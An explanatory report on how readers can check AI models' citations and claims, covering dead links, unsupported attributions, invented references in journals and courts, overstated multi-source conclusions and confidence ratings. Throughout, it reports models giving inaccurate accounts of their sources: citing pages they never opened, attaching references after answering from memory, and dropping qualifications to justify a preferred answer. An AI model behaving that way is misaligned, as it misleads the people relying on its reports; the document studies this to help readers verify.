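Broken links are fairly easy for a model to fix if it can test them. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program, urlhealth, that checks a link and looks for an archived copy, and let three models call it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also called the program but kept proposing links that had already failed its check.

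The result is a little less clean than those figures suggest. Another table in the paper lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's proposed links as probably invented. It also lists 10% to 20% of each model's links as "unknown", often because a website blocked the program. The researchers opened 600 "unknown" links from the earlier test in a real browser, and 11% were dead. If the same share of unknown links was dead in this test, roughly another 2% of GPT-5.1's links did not work.

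Automated checks can wrongly report that a link is broken, so it is worth trying the link in a browser before trusting the report. Of the sampled links that had returned a "forbidden" error, 99.7% led to a working site, although most then showed a paywall or another block. Automated checks can also pass links that don't lead to the source, because some sites return a success status even when they show a "page not found" notice or redirect to another page.

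### Is it on the subject, and does it say what the model attributes to it?

Reading a source's title and summary catches the worst mismatches between the source and the claim it is cited for. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a since-retracted study of China's space industry with errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. The study cited a Chinese government policy document on eye health.

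Current models rarely cite anything so far off the subject, and this makes the test less useful. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program matched each sentence with the pages it cited and tested whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for five of the models:

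| Model | Link works | On the subject | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked at least 94% of the time, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of what the models attributed to them. If every page that supports a sentence is also on its subject, then learning that a page cited by GPT-5.4 is on the subject raises the chance that it supports the sentence only from 47.7% to 50.9%, so the reader still has to find the supporting passage.

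The exact percentages deserve some caution. Employees of the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers wrote the paper. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge model's verdicts, but the paper doesn't say how often they agreed with them. "Unsupported" also covers facts that the page contradicts, facts it doesn't mention and cases where the judge was unsure, so a support rate of 47.7% does not mean that the other 52.3% of the facts were false.

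Two of the scoring rules could make the models look worse than they are. When a passage ends with a citation, the program applies that citation to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation belongs only to the last one. The program also judges each source separately, so if a sentence gives two facts and cites a different page for each, both pages can fail even though together they support the whole sentence.

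For the test of subject, the program cut pages off after 5,000 characters, less than two pages of print, so the judge saw only the start of longer pages. The paper doesn't mention a cut for the test of facts. If the same one applied there, a fact halfway down a long article would have counted as unsupported, and the true rates of support would be higher than reported.

Even so, results from other groups suggest that the problem is real. Onweller and colleagues found no support for 23.2% of the statements Claude Opus 4.5 attributed to its sources and 41.2% of those from GPT-5.2. On HalluHard's research questions with search, the rates were 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The questions and scoring differed, but in both tests a large share of statements was unsupported, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lower rate.

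In an independent 2023 audit that used human judges instead of a model, Liu, Zhang and Liang of Stanford University examined four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Those systems are long out of date, and the figure is a share of sentences, not of citations. Results from DeepResearch Bench, the 2025 test from which Onweller and colleagues drew some of their questions, are less worrying. Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy on that test was 78% to 94%, depending on the system. The rules for counting matter a great deal, and none of these figures is a reliable estimate for an ordinary question.

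Specialised tools have the same weakness. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research products that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

#### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
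|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every level, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

The scoring may explain part of the fall. A model that has read more pages may cite several for one sentence, and each page then has to support the sentence on its own. The paper also doesn't give the number of citations each percentage is based on, and a report based on two tool calls can't cite many pages. Without the first and last rows, the drop for GPT-5.4 is only about 9 percentage points. The decline for Opus 4.6 is smaller overall but steadier. Still, a long list of sources doesn't indicate that a report is accurate.

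#### Comparing a statement with its source

To test by hand whether a page supports a statement, the checker searches the page for something distinctive in the statement, such as a name or number, and reads the text around it. If the search finds nothing, the page may use other words or units, or the fact may be in a table or image. The checker then checks that the page and the statement agree on who did what, when, how much, and under what conditions. A model can easily drop qualifications such as "in mice" or "among those who replied", and readers can easily overlook them.

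*Cited but Not Verified* itself shows why the surrounding text matters. According to its abstract, accuracy "drops by approximately 42% on average" as tool calls rise from 2 to 150. If a chatbot repeated this, a quick check would pass it because the wording matches the source. But the tables show that 42 is the average drop in percentage points, with support falling by 61.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Opus 4.6. Relative to each model's starting level, support fell by 79% and 28%, or 53% on average. A reader who took "42%" in its ordinary sense would expect support to fall from about 79% to 46%, but the two models ended at an average of 37%.

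Some mismatches arise because the model never used the source. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations were "post-rationalized", meaning the model answered from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. Such a document is usually on the right subject and may even support the statement, but any agreement on the details is partly luck.

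A matching passage clears the model of misquoting, but a conclusion drawn from several sources can still overstate them when every individual citation passes.

### Is the source reliable?

Readers can check a source cited by a model through lateral reading, as they would any unfamiliar website. This matters because a model may cite a source without having judged whether it is reliable. OpenAI noted that it had trained WebGPT, an early system that answered questions by browsing, to use sources as evidence but not to judge their reliability. Newer systems may be more selective, but Rao and colleagues found that 18.2% of the links from GPT-5.1's searches led to the discussion site Reddit, even though they had asked the model for academic or scholarly sources.

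Official documents can also contain AI hallucinations. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi who issued a temporary restraining order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted invented passages of legislation and referred to declarations by fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. In October 2026 the appeal court vacated the preliminary injunction and reassigned the case to another judge. Someone who confirmed that the original order said what a model attributed to it would have had good reason to trust the order but would still have been misled.

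For an important statement, the checker should follow the source's references back to where the claim began. With scientific papers, it is also worth searching for a retraction notice, though the lack of one is only weak evidence that a paper is sound. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit in *Fabricated citations*, told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged for invented references remained uncorrected.

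### How many invented references reach print

Invented references in journal papers give some idea of how often people skip even the first of these checks, since each one got past the authors, editors and reviewers.

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research. They searched for each title in two large databases and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how many failed before chatbots came into wide use and counted only the increase since then.

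By August 2025 the increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server for social science, law and the humanities. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This method can't identify which references are invented, and it would also count references that searches failed to find for any other new reason. However, papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI had more unmatched references, which supports the researchers' explanation.

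Topaz and colleagues looked for invented references in about 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed number. Their program compared the title in each reference with the title registered under that number. A language model then screened out mismatches that were only differences in formatting, and the program searched four databases for the remaining titles. It classed a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it.

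The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Based on a sample of 500 entries examined by three reviewers, the researchers estimate that 91% of the references the program flagged as fabricated really were. They did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

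The audit by Topaz and colleagues probably missed many fabricated references. Its results imply that about one reference in 7,700 was fabricated in the last quarter of 2025, assuming papers then had the audit's average number of references. Zhao and colleagues estimate about one in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025, roughly twenty times as many. The most likely reason for the gap is that Topaz and colleagues skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed number. Many of these are books and websites, but invented references are especially likely to be among them because a paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own.

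A second audit led by Topaz covered physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science. According to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), the team checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers and flagged 1,135. Two experts reviewed 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. About one in seven remained unconfirmed, which is a good reason to look up a flagged reference before accusing the author who cited it. The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from about one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026.

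Neither kind of audit can prove that AI was responsible. Practical Neurology notes that the biomedical audit could not determine the cause, and that the researchers also mention misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, as possible causes. The rise comes despite evidence that the newest models have almost stopped inventing references. Topaz attributes it to more people using language models, including older ones, according to UA.News. Papers also take months to appear, so those from early 2026 may have been written with 2025 models.

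Review removes only some of the errors. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, so spot-checking two or three will often miss them. If 2 of a paper's 40 references are invented, a reviewer who checks 3 at random has about a 15% chance of finding one.

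Court filings get a more adversarial check because the other side has a reason to look up every case. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The total was 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that the fall was largely due to better models and tools.

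The database counts only errors that someone caught, so it can't show how many went unnoticed. Invented cases are the easiest to catch. If the total falls, the reason could be that filings contain fewer errors, or partly that the remaining errors are harder to spot, such as real cases that a filing misdescribes.

### Whether people open the links

The evidence suggests that most people rarely check the sources a model cites. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on just 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches were probably for trivial things that didn't need checking, and people may behave differently with a chatbot or a long report. Still, if so few readers open a source, hardly any can be comparing it with the summary.

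People may also overstate how much they check. Rao and colleagues describe a 2026 survey of researchers in which 87% said they always verified references from AI, but 42% said they copied and pasted formatted references without checking them. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least some people must have given both answers. In the same survey, 77% of peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

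Citations seem to make an answer more convincing whether or not anyone reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less. Bad sources may have lowered their trust, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it. Either way, the extra trust was greatest among those who had not opened the citations. Numbered links give a reader no more reason to believe an answer until at least one of them has led to the right passage.

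## Source-checking when the material is complex or unfamiliar

Readers can check a model's claim against the passage it cites only if they understand the passage. Specialists often use ordinary words in technical senses. When a medical paper reports a "significant" improvement, it usually means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, which may still be too small for a patient to notice. If a model cites the paper and writes that a treatment "significantly improves symptoms", it has kept the paper's wording, but many readers will think the improvement is large, which the paper doesn't claim.

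A second document can also change what the first one means. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes a credit associate who has to find out whether a fund may add to one of its holdings. The answer depends on which version of the fund's mandate applied on the day of the meeting, a clause limiting how concentrated its holdings can be, and the fund's current value, which appears in a month-end report. The documents don't refer to each other, so someone who opens an outdated mandate that a model cited will find the clause as described, with no hint that a newer version exists.

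Sometimes a later source contradicts the one the model cites. In 1992 the US Supreme Court applied an "undue burden" test to abortion laws in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. A reader who checks the opinion will find the test there but won't learn that the Court overruled the decision in 2022.

A source may say what the model attributes to it and still be the wrong basis for a decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, discusses whether a source is also adequate for the reader's situation and what the reader means to do, which depends on the study's design, its date, the people it covered and the standing of the institution behind it. The article also cites SourceCheckup, a test of medical answers from language models, which found that answers with working links were not always fully supported. Patients may lack the time, journal access, language or knowledge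 of the field to check sources themselves.

### When the citations hold and the conclusion doesn't

An overstated synthesis is especially hard for a non-specialist to catch. Singha Roy and colleagues call an overstated conclusion "smoothed" only if it draws on evidence from several places and some of that evidence supports at least part of it. A reader who opens the sources will therefore find some support for it.

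One report in their study concluded that three techniques together "ensure" that very large models can run without a sharp rise in response time. The first discards repetitive parts of the input, the second sends each kind of input only to the parts of the model that specialise in it, and the third stops the calculation once further work would add little. The cited documents show that each technique can reduce computation in particular settings. But none of them reports a test of all three together, and each technique adds some work of its own, so the savings may not add up. A reader who checked the techniques one at a time would find support for all three and could easily miss that the sources don't cover the combination.

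The researchers call this pattern unsupported composition and describe two others. In scope expansion, a report presents a result from one set of conditions as a general rule. For example, one report described a family of image-recognition models as needing "substantially fewer parameters" and being less prone to overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples). The evidence supported some advantages in particular comparisons, but these models often have as many parameters as their rivals or more, and can overfit more when data are scarce. In premature closure, a report presents an open question as settled, with phrases such as "definitively proves". The wording of a user's request also matters. Asking which of two approaches is more promising presupposes a winner, and the researchers found that models tended to drop important qualifications to justify a choice.

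To measure smoothing, they had a model extract each report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with all their hedges. They then searched the cited documents twice, first for support for each conclusion and then, sceptically, for evidence against it. Each item from the second search was labelled as counting against the conclusion, illustrating a limit the conclusion already admits, or only reporting a success for some other approach. They also grouped all the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point appeared together.

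A judge model, GPT-5, then scored each conclusion from 1 to 5 by the smallest change needed to make it faithful to this evidence. A conclusion scores 1 if it can stand as written and 2 if it needs only a caveat. It scores 3 if something central has to change, such as its scope or level of confidence. It scores 4 if it has to become much narrower or openly mixed, and 5 if it has to be replaced.

The judge doesn't score a conclusion by counting the items for and against it. One conclusion was that reinforcement learning in which a program can check the model's answers would become a mainstream part of training. The passes found 61 items that supported it and 77 that weighed against it, yet the judge gave it a 2. Most of the contrary evidence showed that the method has limits and rivals, which can also be true of a mainstream method.

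The four question sets had 125 questions in total, 65 of them about AI research. The ranges below cover the four sets. The last column gives the share of cited pages that the system opened while writing.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or worse | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0.2–2% |
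| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | 0–0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | Unknown |

The study dates from October 2026 and covers current systems. QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents, and the GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search. Even the best result, Luna's on one question set, had 22.7% of conclusions needing a change to something central.

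The last column suggests that one cause is citing pages without opening them. Luna opened none of the pages it cited in 45 of its 65 reports on AI research. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph, and qualifications often come later in a document than that. The figures for the two Claude models count only full-page retrievals, because Anthropic encrypts its search results and the researchers couldn't see how much text those contained. Opening pages doesn't always prevent overstatement. QUEST opened the largest share but received only extracts that another model had selected to suit QUEST's stated goal, and it still overstated more than half of its conclusions.

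#### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 of the conclusions themselves. Their scores matched exactly on 58% and were within one point of each other on 96%. The judge model's scores matched the first researcher's exactly on 56% and were within one point on 93%, so it agreed with that researcher about as well as the two researchers agreed with each other.

The first annotator gave a 3 or worse to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or worse. The judge also exaggerated the differences between systems. It gave Luna's conclusions an average of 1.71 and Gemini's 3.04, a gap of 1.33 points, while the first annotator gave them 1.96 and 2.71, a gap of 0.75. The researchers tried two other models as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both were harsher than GPT-5 on average.

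All three judge models and the first annotator ranked Luna above DR Tulu and DR Tulu above Gemini, so that order is better established than any of the percentages. The human scores by system cover only those three, so the large difference between the GPT and Claude models is based only on the judge's scores. Under the scoring rules, the judge also has to treat the extracted evidence as complete, so its scores can't show whether the two passes missed something or whether the report left out important contrary work.

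Models can overstate findings even when they summarise a single source. Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten language models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). According to Singha Roy and colleagues' account of the results, most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts across about 4,900 summaries, and the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise. A summary can turn a finding about one group of patients into a finding about patients in general, and it will still look right to a reader who remembers only the main result.

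### How well specialists do

Knowing the field helps less than one might expect. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited doctoral students who had published as first authors in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions on topics they knew well. Three deep research agents, including OpenAI's and Google's 2025 versions, wrote reports answering them, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers selected about 40 important or likely incorrect statements from each report.

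Among these, the researchers hid 143 statements whose accuracy they knew. They had planted errors in 120, such as a reversed cause and effect, a missing qualifier or a misattributed citation. The other 23 were narrow, true statements with a source that supported them. The specialists knew that the material contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden statements correctly (60.8%) and reported high confidence in their verdicts. Marking every statement as unsupported would have scored 84%. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 120 errors the specialists caught, but the totals give a range. If they got all 23 true statements right, they caught 64 errors, or 53%. If they got every true statement wrong, they caught 87, or 73%. So they missed at least a quarter of the planted errors, and perhaps almost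 half, in reports on their own subjects that they had chosen themselves.

The specialists then reviewed the same statements in three more rounds, each time seeing the verdict and reasoning of an automated checker. The checker was stronger in each round. The researchers warned them that both the checker and their own earlier verdicts could be wrong. Their accuracy on the hidden statements rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

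The paper also reports what happened when the specialist and the checker agreed or disagreed. Its percentages convert to the counts below, which match the first of the three rounds, when the checker ran on GPT-4.1.

| Specialist's own verdict | Checker's verdict | Statements | Specialist right after seeing the checker's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
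| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones, and ended up more accurate than they or the checker had been alone. But when both started out wrong, the specialist never corrected the mistake. Reading someone else's reasoning can help a person notice a mistake only if that reasoning differs from their own.

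These results have several limitations. The test set contains 15 reports, which at three per person implies only five specialists. No group rechecked its work without seeing a model's reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. Of the statements without planted errors, 27% were judged unsupported in the final verdicts, so real errors were common enough in these reports to matter.

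Labelling all 944 statements in the full collection also took more than 400 hours, or at least 25 minutes per statement over all the rounds. The researchers say that a single difficult statement can take hours and that attention fades over a long report.

#### Agreement between specialists

Asking a second specialist doesn't always help. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that a second checker whose field differed slightly from the report's subject often deferred to the first or reached the same superficial judgment, which increased agreement between the two without improving their accuracy.

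How much specialists agree also depends on what they are judging. In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, experts rated the reliability of references cited by two older models, ChatGPT-4.0 and DeepSeek-V3. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.84 for ChatGPT's 45 references and 0.94 for DeepSeek's 268. Only one reference in each set divided them completely. The reliability of a national health organisation or a peer-reviewed oncology study is fairly easy to judge. Deciding whether a conclusion goes too far takes finer judgment, and the two researchers who scored smoothing in their own study gave different scores to 42% of the conclusions. The scales differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that readers can more easily get good help judging a source's quality than judging what follows from it.

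#### Novices and specialists on the same material

A direct comparison would give novices and specialists the same statements and measure each group's catch rate and false alarm rate. The pilot study for *DeepFact* comes close. The researchers asked specialists in reinforcement learning for language models and specialists in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, to check reports on each other's topics. Both topics belong to the same small field, yet the checkers were often slower and made more mistakes. People who had moved on from a topic also had trouble with its newest literature. The paper gives no figures for these effects, and the pilot included no laypeople. If such a small distance from the material matters, they would probably do considerably worse.

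### Judging an expert without being one

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a version of this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two experts disagree, and a novice has to decide which to believe. Many of the experts' statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't judge whether they are true or well supported. If the novice could, there would be no need for an expert. Goldman argues that the novice can still have good reasons to prefer one expert, because some of the evidence about them is indirect. He discusses five kinds of evidence:

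- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree
- what people who can judge expertise say about them, including through degrees and professional accreditation
- signs of interests or biases that might affect their judgment
- their track records

All five work less well when the "expert" is the model, but they still apply to the people who wrote a source. A reader who can't follow a clinical trial can use lateral reading to find out who paid for it, where its authors work and how other researchers received it.

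Of the ways a novice can judge an expert, comparing arguments loses the most reliability when the source is a language model. A novice watching two people debate can notice that one of them keeps leaving objections unanswered, even if the novice doesn't understand the objections. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies can come from debating practice rather than knowledge. A language model produces smooth replies whether it is right or wrong, and it will usually write a rebuttal to any objection the user types. If the user asks one model to argue both sides, that model also determines how strong each side looks.

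Agreement counts only if the people who agree are at least partly independent. Suppose one expert asserts a statement and a second expert agrees. The second opinion multiplies the odds that the statement is true by

P(second agrees | true) / P(second agrees | false)

where both probabilities take it as given that the first expert has already asserted it. If the second expert would agree 90% of the time when the statement is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the odds triple, and an even chance becomes 75%. A follower who repeats whatever the first expert says agrees 100% of the time in both cases, so the odds multiply by one and the novice has learned nothing. Goldman's point is that a crowd of such followers adds no more than one of them. Models that learned from much of the same text, or that read the same web page before answering, are likely to fall somewhere in between.

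Benchmark scores are a rough equivalent of credentials, but a score averages over many questions and is little help in judging a specific statement in a narrow field. A model has no career or shareholdings to protect, though its developer may have commercial interests. The usual way of scoring models also rewards guessing. The wording of a question can bias the answer too, for example by asking for a winner.

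Track record still works best as a test, because a novice can sometimes check an answer that only an expert could have worked out. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse. A layperson can't assess the prediction when it is made, but can see on the day whether it was right. Similarly, a user can ask a model questions from the same field whose answers are already known, and see how often it is right. The questions need to be as obscure as the one that matters, since models do much better on famous subjects than on little-known ones. If the developer replaces the model, the record has to start again.

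Doctors who use chatbots rely partly on expertise that Goldman's novice lacks. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, primary care doctors said they compared answers with their own knowledge and gut feeling, reread them and challenged the model with further questions. Some also looked at which sources it had used and how reliable those were, and said this gave them a sense of security. The study didn't measure how many errors they caught. Given how confident the specialists in *DeepFact* were, feeling secure isn't good evidence that a check has worked.

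### What a non-specialist can do

A sensible start is to ask the model for the exact passage behind a conclusion and read around it in the source. In a scientific paper, it is worth reading the description of who or what the researchers studied and the section on limitations, because authors often put their qualifications there. The three patterns of smoothing suggest further questions that don't require any knowledge of the field:

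- If a conclusion combines several findings, which source tested the combination?
- If it ranks two things, which source compared them under the same conditions?
- If it states a general rule, in how many settings has anyone shown it to hold?

If the model can't name such a source, the reader has good reason to treat the conclusion as the model's own guess. Singha Roy and colleagues identified the patterns in the models' reports but didn't test whether readers who ask about them catch more errors.

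Asking a model to search a large set of documents for a missing qualification is less reliable than reading around a known passage. Sánchez gave six current models 41 questions about invented financial documents, once with only the relevant files and once with those files included in a larger folder. All six were less accurate with the larger folder, with drops ranging from 4 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the hardest questions, which needed five linked look-ups, accuracy with the larger folder ranged from 38% to 71%. Sánchez, who works for a company called Toryx, found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the grading program scored answers, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

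#### Asking for a better-calibrated report

For Luna and Sonnet 5, Singha Roy and colleagues did test a remedy that any user can try. They gave each model the full text of the documents its first report had cited and turned off web search. They also tried adding instructions to state the conditions under which each result held, say where sources disagree, avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion, and admit when the sources don't support one. These are the shares of conclusions that scored 3 or worse on 61 questions about AI research:

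| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions alone did little to reduce Luna's overstated conclusions, perhaps because snippets don't give a model enough information to tell which conditions to mention. Full documents and instructions together removed more than half of the overstated conclusions for both models. But the instructions closely resemble the judge's scoring rules, so part of the gain may come from wording that matches those rules.

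One of the improved answers shows why readers should stay careful even when an answer includes a caveat. The question asked for a comparison of two papers, LIMO and s1, on training models to reason from small sets of examples. With web search only, Luna concluded that LIMO "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance", and the answer scored 4. With the full papers, it reported that LIMO had higher scores but warned that the comparison wasn't controlled, because one study used "greedy decoding" and the other a temperature of zero. The judge gave this answer a 1. Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable next fragment of text, and a temperature of zero normally means the same thing, so the two settings barely differ. The comparison may well be unfair for other reasons. A specialist would notice the mistake quickly, but a layperson would probably find the caveat reassuring.

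#### Looking for the other side

A reader can do the sceptical pass manually by searching for the strongest source that disagrees. It helps to pair the name of the method or treatment with "limitations", "criticism", "failed to replicate" or the name of its main rival. For a court decision, the reader can use a citator, a tool that lists later cases and shows whether any overruled it.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of material improves a report. When Singha Roy and colleagues asked models to revise their reports using the evidence from both passes, scores on a separate marking scheme written by experts rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. Revising without new material raised them by only 0.4 and 1.1. The experiment tested models, not human readers. It also supplied evidence on both sides, so it doesn't show what effect the contrary evidence had by itself.

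Almost any statement has critics, so finding one proves little. The reader should ask whether the criticism concerns the same claim under the same conditions, and whether it changes the conclusion or only adds an exception. The forecast about reinforcement learning had 77 contrary items but needed only a caveat.

A review article can save much of this work because its authors have already surveyed the research on a question and weighed the disagreements. A systematic review also states how they searched and which studies they left out, which makes it harder for them to pick only the convenient ones. If a model's conclusion is more definite than a recent review's, the review is usually the better guide. It is better to read the review itself than to ask a model for a summary, because summaries often overgeneralise. It also helps to check when the review's search ended, since it can't include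 later studies. This advice is based on how reviews are made, not on an experiment with readers.

#### Testing a consequence

Some statements imply predictions that a person can check without understanding the theory. For example, running a line of code on a few awkward lists tests a model's claim that the code sorts correctly. The best test is one that would fail if the statement were false. Suppose a chatbot's diagnosis is that a boiler keeps losing pressure because its expansion vessel has lost its air charge. Any repair that includes topping up the water will restore the pressure for a while, whatever the cause, so a better test is whether the pressure still holds several weeks later. This approach doesn't suit claims that would be dangerous to test if they were wrong, such as a drug dose, or claims about the distant past.

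#### Handing the question to a specialist

When an error would do serious harm and the other checks leave doubt, the remaining option is to ask someone who knows the subject. The results from *DeepFact* suggest choosing someone with detailed knowledge of the specific topic. The researchers preferred current doctoral students to professors because, in pilot audits, the professors were often less familiar with fine details despite their broader expertise.

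The same results suggest how to ask a specialist for help. Sending a whole report risks the fatigue that the researchers saw, so it is better to send the few statements that matter, each with the text around it and the source the model cited. Specialists in the study gave their own verdict before they saw a checker's reasoning, so they had something to compare it with. Someone asking a colleague for help can likewise hold back the model's explanation, and any contrary evidence, until the colleague has given a first opinion. If that opinion matches the model's, the colleague should still say which evidence it rests on, because all 16 errors that specialist and checker both missed at the start of the first round remained at the end of it.

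## Asking a model how confident it is

Finding a specialist takes time, but a model can state its confidence in its own answer within seconds. A reader can ask for a rating along with the answer or in a follow-up message, usually in one of three forms, as in the examples below.

| Form | Example request | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | How likely is your answer to be correct, from 0 to 100? | Ratings bunch near the top |
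| Verbal scale | Is your confidence very low, low, medium, high or very high? | The words have no fixed numerical meaning |
| Probability for each option | How likely is each possible answer? The total should be 100. | Someone has to list the options |

Researchers ask models for their confidence in different ways. For a test with four options per question, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for a percentage and told the models that 25 means a random guess and 50 a coin flip. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked for a probability for every option and rescaled any set that didn't add up to 1. If a model gives four options 80%, 40%, 30% and 10%, the total is 160%, so its 80% becomes 50%.

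*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used a verbal scale of seven confidence ratings, spaced evenly between 0 and 1. "High" therefore counted as 83%, but the answers a model rates "high" may not be right 83% of the time.

Most of these studies use short questions with one answer. A single rating for a whole paragraph is hard to interpret, so it is better to ask about one statement at a time. If each of 12 statements independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 12 are true is only 54%.

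### Where the number comes from

A model produces a confidence rating such as "95%" by predicting text, as it does the rest of its answer. Some features of these ratings look like imitation of people, such as how often they are round numbers. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the ratings from ordinary chat models in one test were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A rating that imitates people can warn of a wrong answer only if something inside the model also tracks whether the answer is right.

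In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) mainly studied the company's Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They gave it a trivia question, its own answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. They tested whether the model worked out the rating when it reached the request or had already stored an assessment by the line break. A language model reads from left to right, so its activity at the line break can't depend on the later request.

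They first calculated the difference between the model's activity on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and added it to the activity at the line break. This raised or lowered the confidence rating. Making the same change one position later had no effect. Next, they copied the activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged.

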